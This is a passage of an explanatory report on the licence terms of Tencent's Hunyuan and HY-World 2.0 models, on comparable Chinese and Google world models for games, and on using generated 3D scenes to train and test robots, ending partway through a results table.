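Users carry most of the legal risk. Tencent does not guarantee that the output is free of other people's intellectual property, and users must defend Tencent against claims that arise from their use. If a generated toy looks too much like a famous cartoon character, for example, the user has to deal with the owner's claim. A user who sues, claiming that the model or its output infringes their own rights, loses the licence. Hong Kong law governs the agreement, and Hong Kong courts have exclusive jurisdiction over disputes.

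### A studio in Canada, a studio in Germany and a robot laboratory

A small studio in Canada, for example, could use Hunyuan3D 2.0 to generate tables and stools for a tavern, edit them and put them in a commercial game for free. Canada is within the licensed territory, and the studio would be well below the user limit. It should mention in the game or on its store page that a machine generated the furniture.

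Selling the game abroad could break the licence. Online stores usually sell in many countries at once, and a sale in Germany would distribute the generated stools outside the licence's territory. Tencent claims no rights in the stools, so it would be hard for the company to argue that it owns them. But it could still end the licence for the breach and require the studio to delete the model. A developer who reads only Tencent's statement that it claims no rights could easily miss this. Before a worldwide release, the studio should ask Tencent for written permission or replace the generated furniture.

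A studio in Germany has no licence. Renting a server in Canada would not help, because the studio would break the terms as soon as it displayed the finished stools in Germany. Hiring a Canadian contractor to generate them would not help either, because the contractor may not send them to Germany.

The studio might be able to use Tencent's commercial service instead. Tencent Cloud (2026) offers its 3D generator under a separate contract with each customer, so the community licence's exclusion doesn't automatically apply. The studio would have to confirm that Tencent accepts German customers for this service. The studio would also depend on Tencent's servers and could not modify the model.

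Individual users have struggled with the same restriction. Arunderan, a user in the EU, noticed that ComfyUI, a program for running image and video models, offered Tencent's HunyuanVideo by default. In the ComfyUI forum thread *Hunyuan License?*, Arunderan asked whether people in the EU could publish videos made with the model on YouTube or use them commercially, and mentioned a rumour that someone had already taken down a video because of the licence. HunyuanVideo's terms, dated December 2024, exclude the same three territories.

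For a robotics laboratory, the main concern is the ban on improving other AI models. A laboratory in Japan, for example, might use cups and plates from Hunyuan3D 2.0 to train a robot arm in simulation to clear a table. The neural network that controls the arm gets better by practising on these objects, so under a literal reading of the ban, the laboratory is using Tencent's output to improve another AI model.

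The exception for derived models probably doesn't cover a network that picks up cups. Tencent defines derived models as modified versions of its model, works based on it, or models trained to perform similarly, and this network does not generate 3D objects.

The ban covers any other AI model, whether or not it competes with Tencent's. The laboratory could argue that Tencent only meant to stop people from copying its generator, but the wording doesn't support that reading, because Tencent included the condition "perform similarly" in its definition of derived models and left it out of the ban.

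The terms are less clear about testing than about training. Measuring how often a finished robot drops a cup does not improve the robot, but using those measurements to retrain it may break the terms, because the ban also covers the model's "results". A hand-written controller with no learned parts would probably be safe. Publishing the cups as a dataset could also be a problem, because people could download it in the UK or South Korea, where the licence does not apply.

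Tencent's announcement of HY-World 2.0, reproduced by King of Computer Media, promotes the system's output for "embodied simulation pipelines", meaning simulations for robots and other AI with a body. If HY-World 2.0's licence contains the same ban, a laboratory that uses the output to train a robot would need separate permission.

### How much the terms vary

HunyuanWorld 1.0's licence excludes the same territories and allows commercial use up to 1 million monthly users, according to CGWORLD (2025), a Japanese computer-graphics magazine.

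The licence for HunyuanImage 3.0, an image generator from September 2025, repeats most of the Hunyuan3D 2.0 licence word for word. But it sets the user limit at 100 million, a hundred times the limit for Hunyuan3D 2.0 (Tencent, 2025). Its exception to the ban on improving other models is also wider, covering Tencent's publicly available Hunyuan models, including those for text, video and 3D. A developer could therefore use HunyuanImage pictures to improve a public Hunyuan video model, but may use Hunyuan3D 2.0 objects to improve only Hunyuan3D 2.0 and its derivatives. Neither exception would cover a robot's control network.

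Judging by these examples, the territorial exclusion is the term most likely to recur in HY-World 2.0's licence. The user limit is harder to predict, so any company with more than a million users should check it before downloading the model.

Tencent notes in its *Usage and Legal Notices* (2025) that parts of Hunyuan3D 2.0 come from other developers and have their own licences. HY-World 2.0 also uses outside models to plan its camera paths, including MoGe-2, Qwen3-VL and SAM 3. A studio has to check the terms for each of them, or replace any whose terms it can't accept.

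### Open weights or open source?

Tencent announced that it was "open-sourcing" HY-World 2.0, and several news sites repeated the word. Many developers would instead call a model with such a licence "open-weight", because people can download its parameters but not use them freely. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public database of software licences, classifies Tencent's Hunyuan3D 2.0 licence (2025) as "source-available", a similar term for code.

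"Open source" has had an agreed meaning in software for decades. Most developers accept the *Open Source Definition*, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit founded in 1998. Under this definition, a licence may not discriminate against any person or group, or against any field of work. Tencent's Hunyuan3D 2.0 licence does both. It grants no rights to users in the United Kingdom, for example, and it prohibits military use.

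In 2024, the organisation added the *Open Source AI Definition*. It requires that anyone can use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without asking permission. Developers must also publish the weights, the code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. They don't have to publish the data itself. By this standard, changing the licence alone would not make HY-World 2.0 open source, because its April release plan did not include training code.

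The European Open Source AI Index's *Hunyuan* entry shows the same gap for one of Tencent's text models. It links to the weights, but the fields for training data are empty. Users have also objected on Hugging Face, where a post called *License...?* quotes the territorial exclusion and the rules of use at length.

There is still a good case for publishing models on Tencent's terms. A small studio in Canada can inspect and retrain Hunyuan3D 2.0 and run it offline without paying per object. World Labs' customers can do none of this with Marble. The user limit also prevents a larger rival from building a competing service on Tencent's work for free. If Tencent could only publish models without restrictions, it might keep more of them private, as it did with Hunyuan3D 2.5.

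That argument supports the user limit much better than the territorial exclusion, since a two-person studio in Lyon threatens Tencent no more than one in Montreal does. The argument also doesn't justify the term "open source", which leads users to expect rights they don't have.

### Why Europe, Britain and South Korea?

Tencent gives no reason for the exclusion in the licence. The usual explanation, regulation, is an inference. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sets rules for companies that supply general-purpose AI models, including on documentation and copyright. By excluding the EU, Tencent could argue that it does not supply its models there.

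The explanation fits South Korea and Britain less well. The HunyuanVideo licence, which excludes South Korea, is dated three weeks before the country's parliament passed its AI law on 26 December 2024, though Tencent may have been anticipating the law. Britain had no comparable AI law at the time.

Data protection is another possible reason, since all three territories have strict privacy laws and training data can include pictures of real people. But Tencent does not exclude Brazil, which also has such a law. The company may simply have excluded the places where its lawyers saw the most risk.

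It is also unclear why a model that generates 3D objects would need this restriction. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply most clearly to large language models, which can do many different tasks, yet Tencent lifted the restriction for that kind of model in 2026.

### Apache 2.0 for some models

Tencent (2026) released a preview of its language model Hy3 on 23 April 2026, a week after HY-World 2.0. The preview's Hugging Face page listed the licence as "other", the site's label for non-standard terms. The finished Hy3 came with the Apache 2.0 licence, as Willison (2026) noted in *tencent/Hy3* on 6 July. This standard open-source licence lets anyone use, modify and sell the work, in any country and for any purpose, as long as they keep the required notices.

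In its announcement, Tencent stressed that developers worldwide could download Hy3. It also named Cafe24, a South Korean e-commerce company, among the partners that would offer the model to their customers. Tencent said it chose the licence to support experimentation and collaboration. Complaints from users may also have contributed. In a Hugging Face post titled *Thank you for the model and the license change!*, ilintar, who said they were in the EU, thanked Tencent for listening to feedback.

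The AI Act may also have contributed, though this is again an inference. It exempts general-purpose models from some documentation duties if they have a free and open-source licence and public weights, unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. A model under a community licence with a user limit and a list of banned uses would not qualify.

Tencent uses Apache 2.0 for only some of its models. It used the licence in October for Hy-Nomas, its newer online video world model. But on 18 November it released the weights of the language model Hy4 flash under its own "Tencent Hy License", according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026). TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reported that the much larger Hy4 came out two days later under Apache 2.0. Users therefore have to check each model's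 licence, even for models from the same family released in the same week.

An Apache licence covers only the release it accompanies, so none of these releases changed the terms of HY-World 2.0. The studio in Germany can use Hy3 to write dialogue for its tavern, but it still may not use Hunyuan3D 2.0 to make the tavern's furniture.

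## Chinese open-weight world models for games, 2025 to 2026

Two other Chinese developers published world models for games at about the same pace as Tencent. Skywork, the AI arm of the internet company Kunlun Wanwei, makes the Matrix-Game series. Robbyant, a company that Ant Group set up in February 2025, makes LingBot-World. Nearly all of these models are online video world models. So are Google's Genie models, but Google does not publish their weights.

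### The first releases

Skywork released Matrix-Game 1.0 in the first half of 2025 and version 2.0 in August. Version 2.0 ran at 25 frames a second on one data-centre chip, fast enough to play live, according to 智东西's *Matrix-Game 3.5WAIC首发！开源世界模型一哥，这次要“造世界”不只是“拍视频* (2026). *WorldFoundry* (2026), a paper on shared software for running world models, reports that version 2.0's scenes changed in appearance during longer sessions, and finds the first LingBot-World and Tencent's WorldPlay more coherent in the cases it examines.

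Skywork's Matrix-3D, also from August 2025, is closer to HY-World 2.0. It generates a panoramic video along a camera path, guided by renderings of a rough mesh, and then converts the video into a 3D scene. Because every frame shows all directions, the video captures more of the scene than an ordinary video along the same path would.

Robbyant released LingBot-World in January 2026, with its weights and the code to run it. *Advancing Open-source World Models* (2026), its technical report, calls it the only highly capable model of its kind that was fully open. The model builds on Wan2.2, an open video generator from Alibaba, and has two networks of 14 billion parameters each. In a later benchmark it ran on eight chips and used 454 gigabytes of memory, so few people could have run it at home. Xu and colleagues ranked it third for following commands in first-person view but tenth for memory.

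Matrix-Game 3.0 followed in March with 5 billion parameters. It ran at up to 40 frames a second at 720p and stayed stable for about a minute, according to *Matrix-Game 3.0* (2026).

### July 2026: an hour of play, or a room that stays put

The next two releases tackled different weaknesses. LingBot-World 2.0 was designed to keep running, and Matrix-Game 3.5 to remember places.

*Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LingBot-World 2.0 as having no limit on how long users can interact with it. The researchers first trained the model to continue a video from past frames alone, then distilled it for speed. They also added two AI agents, a "pilot" that plans and carries out the character's behaviour and a "director" that introduces new things into the scene, such as a monster or drifting ash. Several players can enter the same world.

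The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 tested an early version in *LingBot-World 2.0 实测* (2026). A world was ready about two seconds after the tester supplied a picture and a prompt. The tester could type an event, such as turning the hero into a random animal, and assign it to a key. One session lasted more than ten minutes, and the developers' own test ran for 60 minutes across 20 scenes.

But when the tester walked a dog back to where it had started, there was a wall that hadn't been there before. The test version kept only a few seconds of spatial memory, which let it generate new content with almost no delay. Robbyant planned to let users of the public version adjust this setting, though a longer memory takes more computation. So even if the model can generate an hour of continuous video, a house may be gone when the player returns after five minutes. This fits Xu and colleagues' third-person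 results, in which LingBot-World 2.0 ranked first for visual quality but fourth of five for memory.

Robbyant released the 14-billion-parameter model under a non-commercial licence and planned to follow it with a distilled 1.3-billion-parameter version under a licence that allows commercial use. The smaller model was meant to run at 720p and 60 frames a second on a consumer graphics card. A small studio could therefore experiment with the larger model, but to sell a game it would need the smaller one or a separate agreement.

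Skywork launched Matrix-Game 3.5 on 19 July. WorldPlay retrieves whole old frames, which can bring back a frame showing a corridor wall instead of the red armchair behind it. *Matrix-Game 3.5* (Qian, Wang et al., 2026) avoids this problem by storing small patches of each frame, along with 3D positions calculated from depth maps.

When the player turns back towards the room, a program projects the stored patches into the new view. If several land on the same spot, it keeps the nearest one. Patches of the corridor wall stay on the wall, so they cannot replace the armchair. The diffusion model generates whatever the patches don't cover.

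To avoid searching every old frame, the program chooses up to five for each new one:

next frame = the one that covers the most cells not yet covered.

Suppose one old frame covers 60 per cent of the new view. A second covers 55 per cent, but the first already covers 50 of those 55 points. A third covers 20 per cent, all of it new. After the first frame, the program picks the third, because it adds 20 points of coverage and the second adds only 5.

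The patch memory excludes moving objects, because a car driving down a street would leave patches in many places and produce a row of ghost cars. To detect movement, another program projects each car, person or animal from one frame into another and checks whether the projection matches the object's position there. Only objects that match, such as parked cars, enter the memory. For the player's character, the model instead keeps four reference pictures throughout the session.

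智东西 presented this as the industry's first patch memory aligned with 3D geometry. Qian and colleagues themselves say they follow an earlier method, MosaicMem.

They tested the model on the one-minute video benchmark from SANA-WM, an Nvidia world model. On the simpler paths, its average rotation error was 1.63 degrees, compared with 4.50 for the best version of SANA-WM, 10.47 for the first LingBot-World and 17.89 for WorldPlay. WorldPlay's picture quality score fell from 70 to 47 between the first and last ten seconds, but its developers had said it could generate only about 30 seconds of video.

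The evidence that Matrix-Game 3.5 has better memory is weaker. When the camera returned to an earlier view, its PSNR was 14.56, almost the same as LingBot-World's 14.59. It led on SSIM, which measures how similar two pictures are in structure. Qian and colleagues argue that PSNR penalises legitimate changes, such as moving leaves or people. That is true, but SSIM also compares matching positions in the two pictures, so the objection also weakens their best result, the lead on SSIM.

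These scores come from the undistilled model, which produced only about 11 one-minute videos an hour. The distilled model generates up to 20 frames a second at 720p on one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. Qian and colleagues show that its pictures stay coherent for a minute, but the benchmark scores don't measure how accurately it steers.

### Hy-Nomas: Tencent returns to video

Tencent's next open world model after HY-World 2.0 was Hy-Nomas, released in October 2026 and again a video model. The earlier *HY-World 1.5* report had described Tencent's first 3D system as slow to generate and unable to respond in real time. Hy-Nomas accepts free-form written instructions as well as camera control. It has 8 billion parameters and is built on Tencent's general video generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5.

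The user directs the world in turns. For example, the user might enter "the woman picks up the cup" in one turn and move the camera towards the window in the next. A vision-language model, which Tencent calls the Prompt Enhancer, uses the video so far to expand the request into a detailed description of the next segment, and sets the segment's length. Hy-Nomas then generates the segment.

Within a segment, every frame can influence every other frame, so the model needs the whole camera path before it generates the segment. This suits someone directing a scene better than someone playing an action game, who changes direction several times a second.

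Early versions of the model repeated actions. After a woman had picked up a cup, for example, she might do it again because later segments could still draw on the sentence about picking it up. Tencent therefore divided each description in two. The description of the place stays available for the rest of the session, while the sentence about the cup affects only the frames in which she should pick it up. After that, the model still has earlier frames showing the cup in her hand, but no longer has the instruction. With this change, actions also happened in the wrong order less often.

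For the camera, the model receives the movement from each frame to the next,

ΔP_t = P_{t−1}⁻¹ · P_t,

where P_t is the camera pose in frame t. A step forward gives the same ΔP in the kitchen as in the garden. Unlike WorldPlay, Hy-Nomas therefore doesn't receive the camera's position in the scene as a whole, which it could use to look up an old view. It has to recognise a place from the stored features of earlier video.

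At 24 frames a second, a minute of video has about 1,440 frames, which the encoder compresses into about 361 latent frames. Hy-Nomas uses one latent cell for every 32-by-32 block of pixels, so a frame of 1,280 by 704 pixels has 40 × 22 = 880 cells, and the whole minute has about 318,000. That fits within the 360,000 tokens that Tencent used for training. HunyuanVideo 1.5 used one cell for every 16-by-16 block, which would give the same minute four times as many cells.

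The stronger compression damages textures. In scenes with complex natural detail, the original decoder produced a repeating grid, so Tencent trained a diffusion model to restore realistic detail during decoding.

To limit the build-up of errors from one segment to the next, Tencent trained Hy-Nomas on its own imperfect output. During training, the program turns a noisy segment x_t into a nearly clean one in a single step:

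x̃ = x_t + (s − t)·v,

where v is the velocity the network predicts and t runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for clean video. The target s is a random value between 0.1 and 0.3, so the result keeps a little noise. The model then has to continue from this flawed segment instead of the real one. Distillation finally cuts the number of steps from 100 to four.

Tencent generated a 100-second video in seven segments on one RTX 4090, a gaming card, using 20.5 of its 24 gigabytes of memory. To save memory, the program stores most numbers in 8 bits, moves idle parts of the system to the computer's main memory and keeps only a limited stretch of earlier video. Tencent warns that these measures can cause small differences that become more visible over successive segments. It gives no frame rate for this set-up, so the result does not show that the card can generate video in real time.

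The Prompt Enhancer, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.8-27B, also needs memory. At one byte for each of its 27 billion parameters, it would not fit on the same card. A home user would have to compress it further, run it elsewhere or write the structured prompts another way.

### How Hy-Nomas compares

Tencent tested Hy-Nomas on 280 cases, in which groups of three trained annotators compared its videos with those of other models. Hy-Nomas won 75 per cent of cases against LingBot-World 2.0 for following written instructions, and 65 per cent against Happy Oyster, a closed model from Alibaba. But LingBot-World 2.0 was not designed for free-form text, and Tencent had to adapt it for the test. Models that needed a starting picture also received the first frame of Hy-Nomas's own video, which may have suited Hy-Nomas better than the others.

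Google's Genie 3 could be tested only on camera control and memory. On camera control, Hy-Nomas beat Genie 3 more often than it lost. For memory, the annotators compared what the models showed when the camera returned to an object such as a toolbox. Genie 3 won 18 of the 60 cases, Hy-Nomas won 8, and 34 were ties. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time, so the result favours Genie 3 but is not conclusive. Against LingBot-World 2.0, Hy-Nomas won 35 cases and lost one.

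The *Hy-Nomas* report suggests that more training videos in which the camera returns to its starting point could improve memory. Describing in the prompt what the camera should show when it returns helped in some cases. Neither method would keep a wall clock running while it is out of view.

Developers can adapt the model to their own style with about 100 example videos. Tencent did this with cinematic footage, and annotators preferred the adapted model for following instructions and for physical plausibility. But the adapted model was worse at camera control, where it won 19 per cent of comparisons and lost 37 per cent. Tencent suspects that the examples contained too few kinds of camera movement. A studio that trains the model on its own art should therefore use examples with varied camera movement as well as the right colours.

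Hy-Nomas has the most permissive known terms of the Tencent world models discussed here. Its Apache 2.0 license allows even a studio in Germany to use it in a commercial game.

Tencent kept working on 3D when it returned to video. In November it released Hy3D 3.6, which makes single objects. At the beginning of December, HY-World 2.0 was still its newest numbered release for whole 3D scenes.

### Letting code keep track of the world

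Some developers use a game engine to track facts, such as whether a door is locked, and use the video model only to draw the result.

*Code World Model* (August 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent writes a program for the world. The program moves simple shapes, and a video model turns pictures of them into realistic video. The shapes, called a proxy, specify for the video model where things are and how they move. They are not meant to be a finished 3D world.

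Skywork took the same direction in October. *Matrix-Game 4.0* (Zhang, Qian et al., 2026) uses an ordinary game engine to calculate collisions, health and quest progress. The engine sends the video model simple pictures with a black sky, a grey checkerboard for the ground, boxes for buildings, and cylinders topped with spheres for trees. Every few frames, a program also sends the model a description of the visible objects and what has happened to them. If the player shoots at an oil barrel, the engine calculates whether the shot hits, and the video model draws the explosion.

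The same division works for objects that an AI agent adds during play. If the player opens a door with nothing behind it, the agent can propose a storeroom with a locked chest. Once the engine records the chest, the chest stays locked until the rules allow the player to open it, however long the player is away.

Matrix-Game 4.0 runs at 480p and 60 frames a second on one RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card. The picture responds 112 milliseconds, or about seven frames, after a key press. Zhang and colleagues released the code, weights and simple 3D models.

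However, they train a separate video model for each game. Their training footage covers four settings, with 290 to 643 hours for each, and every clip exists in both a simple and a detailed version. To make a game set in an underwater city, a developer may therefore have to build a detailed city first, record it and train a new model. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, finds that this dependence is common because most such models can use only the kind of proxy they were trained on.

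Code World Model 2.0, which Ant Group released in November with Westlake University and Zhejiang University, addresses this limit. Its drawing model, Invoker-Render, accepts five kinds of proxy, from a few boxes to detailed skeletons. A box is enough to steer a car, while a skeleton can specify how a fighter moves an arm. The team trained the model on about 200 hours of video paired with proxies at different levels of detail, according to 机器之心's *给世界模型装上“生成式显卡”！Code World Model 2.0实现30分钟一镜到底* (2026).

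In one demonstration, a person drove a racing car with a game controller for 30 minutes without a cut or reset. Code set the car's position, so the model's achievement was to keep the car's appearance and the track stable. A single race is limited evidence for other kinds of game, and the longest comparisons with another method lasted about five minutes.

The team also compared Invoker-Render with three similar models on 140 test sequences. Gemini 3.8 Flash, an AI model, judged the videos without being told which model had made them, and chose Invoker-Render in 62.9 to 92.9 per cent of cases. People might judge differently, particularly on how the game feels to play.

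Live use relies on a system with eight graphics chips. Invoker-Render also builds on MiniMax-H3, a video model from another Chinese company, which can affect licensing. For example, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) released the small addition to MiniMax-H3 described in *H3-World* under Apache 2.0, but anyone who uses it also needs the MiniMax-H3 weights, which have their own licence. Code World Model 2.0 users should therefore check the terms of both Invoker-Render and MiniMax-H3.

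### Google's closed models

Google previewed Genie 3 in August 2025. It opened the model to US subscribers to its most expensive AI plan on 29 January 2026 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). Each session lasted at most one minute, according to 爱范儿.

Genie 4 followed in late October. It was Google's first real-time world model to generate sound, and only selected testers could use it at first, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026). Google began opening it to eligible subscribers on 18 November, according to *Genie 4 is now available* (gen-ai.news, 2026).

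Genie is easier to try than any of the Chinese models because subscribers need no expensive chip or technical knowledge. But a studio cannot train it on its own art or keep a copy in case Google changes or withdraws the service.

The table lists the main models by date. "Open weights" alone says nothing about commercial use.

| Model | Date | Output | Playable length | Size (parameters) | Access or licence |
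|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | Video | 1 minute per session | Not public | Closed |
| Matrix-3D | August 2025 | 3D scene | No time limit | Several models | Open weights |
| LingBot-World | January 2026 | Video | About a minute | Two networks of 14 billion | Open weights |
| HY-World 2.0 | April 2026 | 3D files | No time limit | Several models | Tencent community licence |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | July 2026 | Video | 1 hour in a test | 14 billion; 1.3 billion planned | Non-commercial; commercial version planned |
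| Matrix-Game 3.5 | July 2026 | Video | About a minute | 5 billion | Open weights |
| Matrix-Game 4.0 | October 2026 | Video drawn over a game engine | No set limit | 5 billion | Open weights |
| Hy-Nomas | October 2026 | Video | 100 seconds in an example | 8 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Genie 4 | October 2026 | Video | About 2 minutes | Not public | Closed |
| Code World Model 2.0 | November 2026 | Video drawn over code | 30 minutes in a demonstration | Based on MiniMax-H3 | Open weights; base model has its own terms |

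### Where HY-World 2.0 fits

HY-World 2.0 and Matrix-3D are the only models in the table that produce 3D scenes instead of video, so playable length matters little for them. CnTechPost drew a similar contrast when HY-World 2.0 launched, saying that Genie 3 could generate only short videos. Genie 3 does output video instead of 3D scenes, but this description leaves out that it responds to the player.

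HY-World 2.0 suits a village that players will visit for months, while Hy-Nomas suits a quick test of whether a flying-carpet chase looks exciting. Neither supplies game rules, such as what happens when the carpet hits a tower.

Systems built on a game engine can supply those rules, and HY-World 2.0 might be useful to them. Its collision mesh shows where the walls and floors are, much as a proxy does, and Invoker-Render accepts plain shaded shapes as input. A developer could try using the mesh as the proxy and letting the video model add flickering lamps and moving water. It is unclear whether the result would look right, because a generated mesh may have holes and rough surfaces that were not in the video model's training data.

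### Why publish the weights?

Developers give several reasons for publishing their models, and journalists have suggested others. The most common reason is to attract outside developers. Zhang and colleagues say they want to give researchers a foundation and make it easier to prototype games. There is good evidence that publication attracts outside developers. A team led by Saining Xie of New York University built Solaris, a video world model for several players, on Matrix-Game 2.0. Nvidia and Zhejiang University built another system on version 3.0, according to 智东西. However, these are research projects, so they provide little evidence of whether game studios are adopting the models.

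Wide use can also give a company influence. In a very favourable article, *世界模型迎来「中国引领时刻」，昆仑万维 Matrix-Game 3.5 要迈向真实世界*, 幸 (2026) argues that Skywork's commitment to open release gives it the power to define standards. Other researchers do compare their work with Matrix-Game, but Qian and colleagues themselves relied on a benchmark from Nvidia's SANA-WM.

A company that rents out computers may hope that free models will bring it customers. The clearest example is Huawei Cloud, which in November published a world model for robots trained on Huawei's own Ascend chips, along with code for adapting it. 钛媒体's *世界模型变天了* (2026) argues that competition will depend on how many teams work on a company's platform. This is the journalist's interpretation, and it is plausible for Huawei's release. It is less plausible for Hy-Nomas, because Tencent put considerable work into making the model run on a single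 gaming card, and the Apache 2.0 license lets rival cloud companies offer it too.

Robbyant published the best version of LingBot-World 2.0 under a licence that allows only non-commercial use. Researchers can test and improve it, while Robbyant keeps the option of charging businesses. The company also planned to offer online access and developer tools through partners such as Reactor. These choices are consistent with a plan to sell the large model, but they don't prove that Robbyant has one.

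Competition with closed American models is the hardest motive to establish. Chinese developers regularly compare their models with Genie, and *Advancing Open-source World Models* presents openness as the main advantage of LingBot-World. But Chinese companies also keep some strong models closed. Alibaba did not publish the weights of Happy Oyster, which it unveiled on the same day that Tencent released HY-World 2.0 (Build Fast with AI, *Tencent & Alibaba Drop World Models on the Same Day*, 2026). However, both LingBot-World and Matrix-Game 3.5 are built on Alibaba's open Wan2.2 generator.

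The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published a test of 16 world models in November. Closed models averaged 48.7 points and open ones 30.3, according to 钛媒体. Kling 4.0, a closed model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, scored highest with 53.32 points, so the divide between open and closed models is not simply one between China and America. Given the gap in scores, open release may appeal most to companies whose models would attract less attention on quality alone.

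## Generated worlds for training and testing robots

A robot needs many attempts to learn to clear a table, and real attempts are slow and expensive. After each one, someone has to put the plates back and judge whether the robot succeeded. People can demonstrate the task instead, but 科技日报 reports that they have to repeat it many times in motion-capture equipment to produce enough data. In a simulator, a program can reset the table immediately, check where the plates are and run many copies of the room in parallel.

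According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, hand-built simulation scenes take a long time to make and tend to be few and tidy. A robot trained only in tidy kitchens may fail in a cluttered one. Generators such as HY-World 2.0 could supply more variety, and Tencent lists robot simulation among the system's uses. But the *HY-World 2.0* paper contains no robot experiments, so the evidence has to come from the files the system generates and from studies of other generators.

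### What a simulator needs from a scene

*3D Generation for Embodied AI and Robotic Simulation* (Ye, Mao et al., 2026) sets four conditions for scenes that a physics simulator can use with little manual work. The scene needs sound geometry at a consistent scale, physical properties such as mass, joints for any moving parts, and a file format that the simulator accepts. The table splits these conditions into more specific needs and compares them with what HY-World 2.0 provides.

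| Need | Why it matters to a robot | HY-World 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct scale | An arm has a fixed reach | Partly: depths agree with one another, but real-world size is untested |
| Collision surfaces | Wheels need a floor, and grippers need something to touch | Partly: a coarse mesh of unmeasured accuracy |
| Separate objects | The robot has to lift a cup without the table | No |
| Mass and friction | They determine how hard to grip and push | No |
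| Moving parts | Doors swing and drawers slide | No |
| Suitable files | The simulator has to load the scene | Yes, after conversion |

The file format is the easiest problem to fix. *WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) loads scenes from Marble into Nvidia's simulator Isaac Sim by converting the splats with an existing tool and importing the mesh as an invisible solid. The paper names HY-World 2.0 as a possible replacement for Marble if its outputs are compatible.

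### Crossing a room and opening a drawer

Suppose a developer wants a wheeled robot to cross a generated living room and open the top drawer of a cabinet.

HY-World 2.0 supports the first half of this task fairly well. The splats supply the images for the robot's camera, and the mesh supplies the floor, the walls and obstacles such as the sofa. *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026) reports that robots trained to navigate in splat-based simulators have navigated the real world without further training. However, the paper discusses this work among methods that reconstruct real places, and a generated room may contain faults that a scan would not. For example, the mesh could be missing thin chair legs, and the robot would learn to drive through them.

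The surface quality a generated scene needs depends on the robot. *RoboField* (2026) describes route planning in generated scenes for drones, four-legged robots, humanoids and a worm-like robot. The planning program maps which parts of the space are occupied for a drone crossing ruins, and for a four-legged robot in a forest it also has to find ground that can support the feet.

Scale matters when a robot reaches for a cabinet handle. If the whole room is 10 per cent too large, a handle that should be 75 centimetres above the floor is at 82.5 centimetres, and a robot that learns to reach that high will miss a real handle.

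The second half of the task does not work at all, because the drawer front is part of the same surface as the rest of the cabinet and has no space behind it. The handle may be a bump in the mesh or only a picture on a flat surface. As with the bakery door, the developer has to add a working replacement, here a cabinet with a hollow drawer on a sliding joint.

The drawer also needs a mass and some friction. If the robot pulls with force F against friction f, a drawer of mass m accelerates at

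a = (F − f)/m.

A 3-kilogram drawer pulled with 10 newtons of force against 4 newtons of friction accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. The same pull would not move a drawer with 12 newtons of friction. A robot that has practised only on the first drawer may never learn to pull harder, so developers often vary values such as friction and mass during training.

The simulator can also read the joint's position and count an attempt as a success once the drawer is, say, 20 centimetres open. In a generated scene without joints, the training program has no such position to read.

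### Making a generated room usable

The generated tabletops in Lu and colleagues' Marble scenes are bumpy, so they use a program to find the largest flat work surface and adjust the mesh until the surface's height varies by no more than a centimetre. They also use printed markers to help align the simulated camera, robot and table with the real ones.

To join several rooms into a house, the program also needs the true scale. It uses the height h at which the real panoramic camera stood:

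α = h/d,

where d is the distance from the camera to the floor in the reconstruction. If h is 1.5 metres and d is 0.6 units, one unit equals 2.5 metres. This works for panoramas of real rooms. In a room that HY-World 2.0 has invented from a sentence, there was no camera to measure, so the developer would have to assume a height or the size of a familiar object such as a door.

The objects that the robot handles also come from outside the generated scene. A separate model reconstructs rigid objects, such as cups, from pictures. For objects that bend or have joints, the program picks a similar item from a library of prepared 3D models. The cabinet with the drawer would come from that library, and the generated room would surround it.

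Lu and colleagues then tested whether such rooms help real robots. They trained two small, inexpensive arms on demonstrations from the real world, simulation or both. Their "digital twin" is a simulated copy of the real room, and their "digital cousins" are variations that change its style, lighting and layout and replace its objects with others of the same kinds. The table gives average success on real robots.

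| Training demonstrations | Unfamiliar rooms | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real | 33% | 27% |
| 50 from the digital twin | 33% | 25% |
| 100 real | 37% | 35% |
| 100 with random lighting and textures | 48% | 40% |
| 50 real and 50 from digital cousins | 55% | 48% |

Simulated demonstrations were about as useful as real ones, and training in varied rooms helped more than additional practice in the real room. Each configuration had only 20 real trials, so small differences in the table mean little, but the 18-point gain in unfamiliar rooms over training on 100 real demonstrations is substantial. The best robots still failed about half the time.

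*Physical AI* describes two earlier experiments that fit this pattern. In the first, robots trained entirely on pictures from SplatSim, which draws simulated scenes with splats, succeeded in 86.25 per cent of real trials, compared with 97.5 per cent for robots trained on real data. In the second, robots that had practised in a set of digital cousins succeeded in 90 per cent of trials in the original real scene, while those that had practised only in a faithful copy of that scene succeeded in 25 per cent. A generator that gets details of a room wrong may therefore still be useful for training, provided it produces many different rooms and the physics is right.

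### A hundred generated scenes

The most detailed robot study comes from the Chinese company Horizon Robotics. In *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds*, Choi, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated 100 tabletop scenes in which a robot arm had to pick up one object and place it on another. A language model turned an instruction such as "put the pen in the pen holder" into a list of objects and their positions, and a generator called EmbodiedGen made the scene. A further check discarded physically implausible scenes.

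To control the arm, Choi and colleagues started with π₀, a model that turns a camera picture and a written instruction into movements and had already been trained on recordings of real robots. They trained it further by trial and error in simulation, rewarding it only for completing the task. They also varied the lighting and the positions of the camera, robot and objects. Training took five days on eight graphics cards.

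The tests used simulated scenes that the robot had not practised in. One set of 25 scenes used objects from Tencent's Hunyuan3D 2.1, which had not been used in training.

| Practice scenes | Success in practice scenes | New EmbodiedGen scenes | Scenes with Hunyuan3D objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.6% | 10.2% |
| 3 built by hand | 96.7% | 36.5% | 38.4% |
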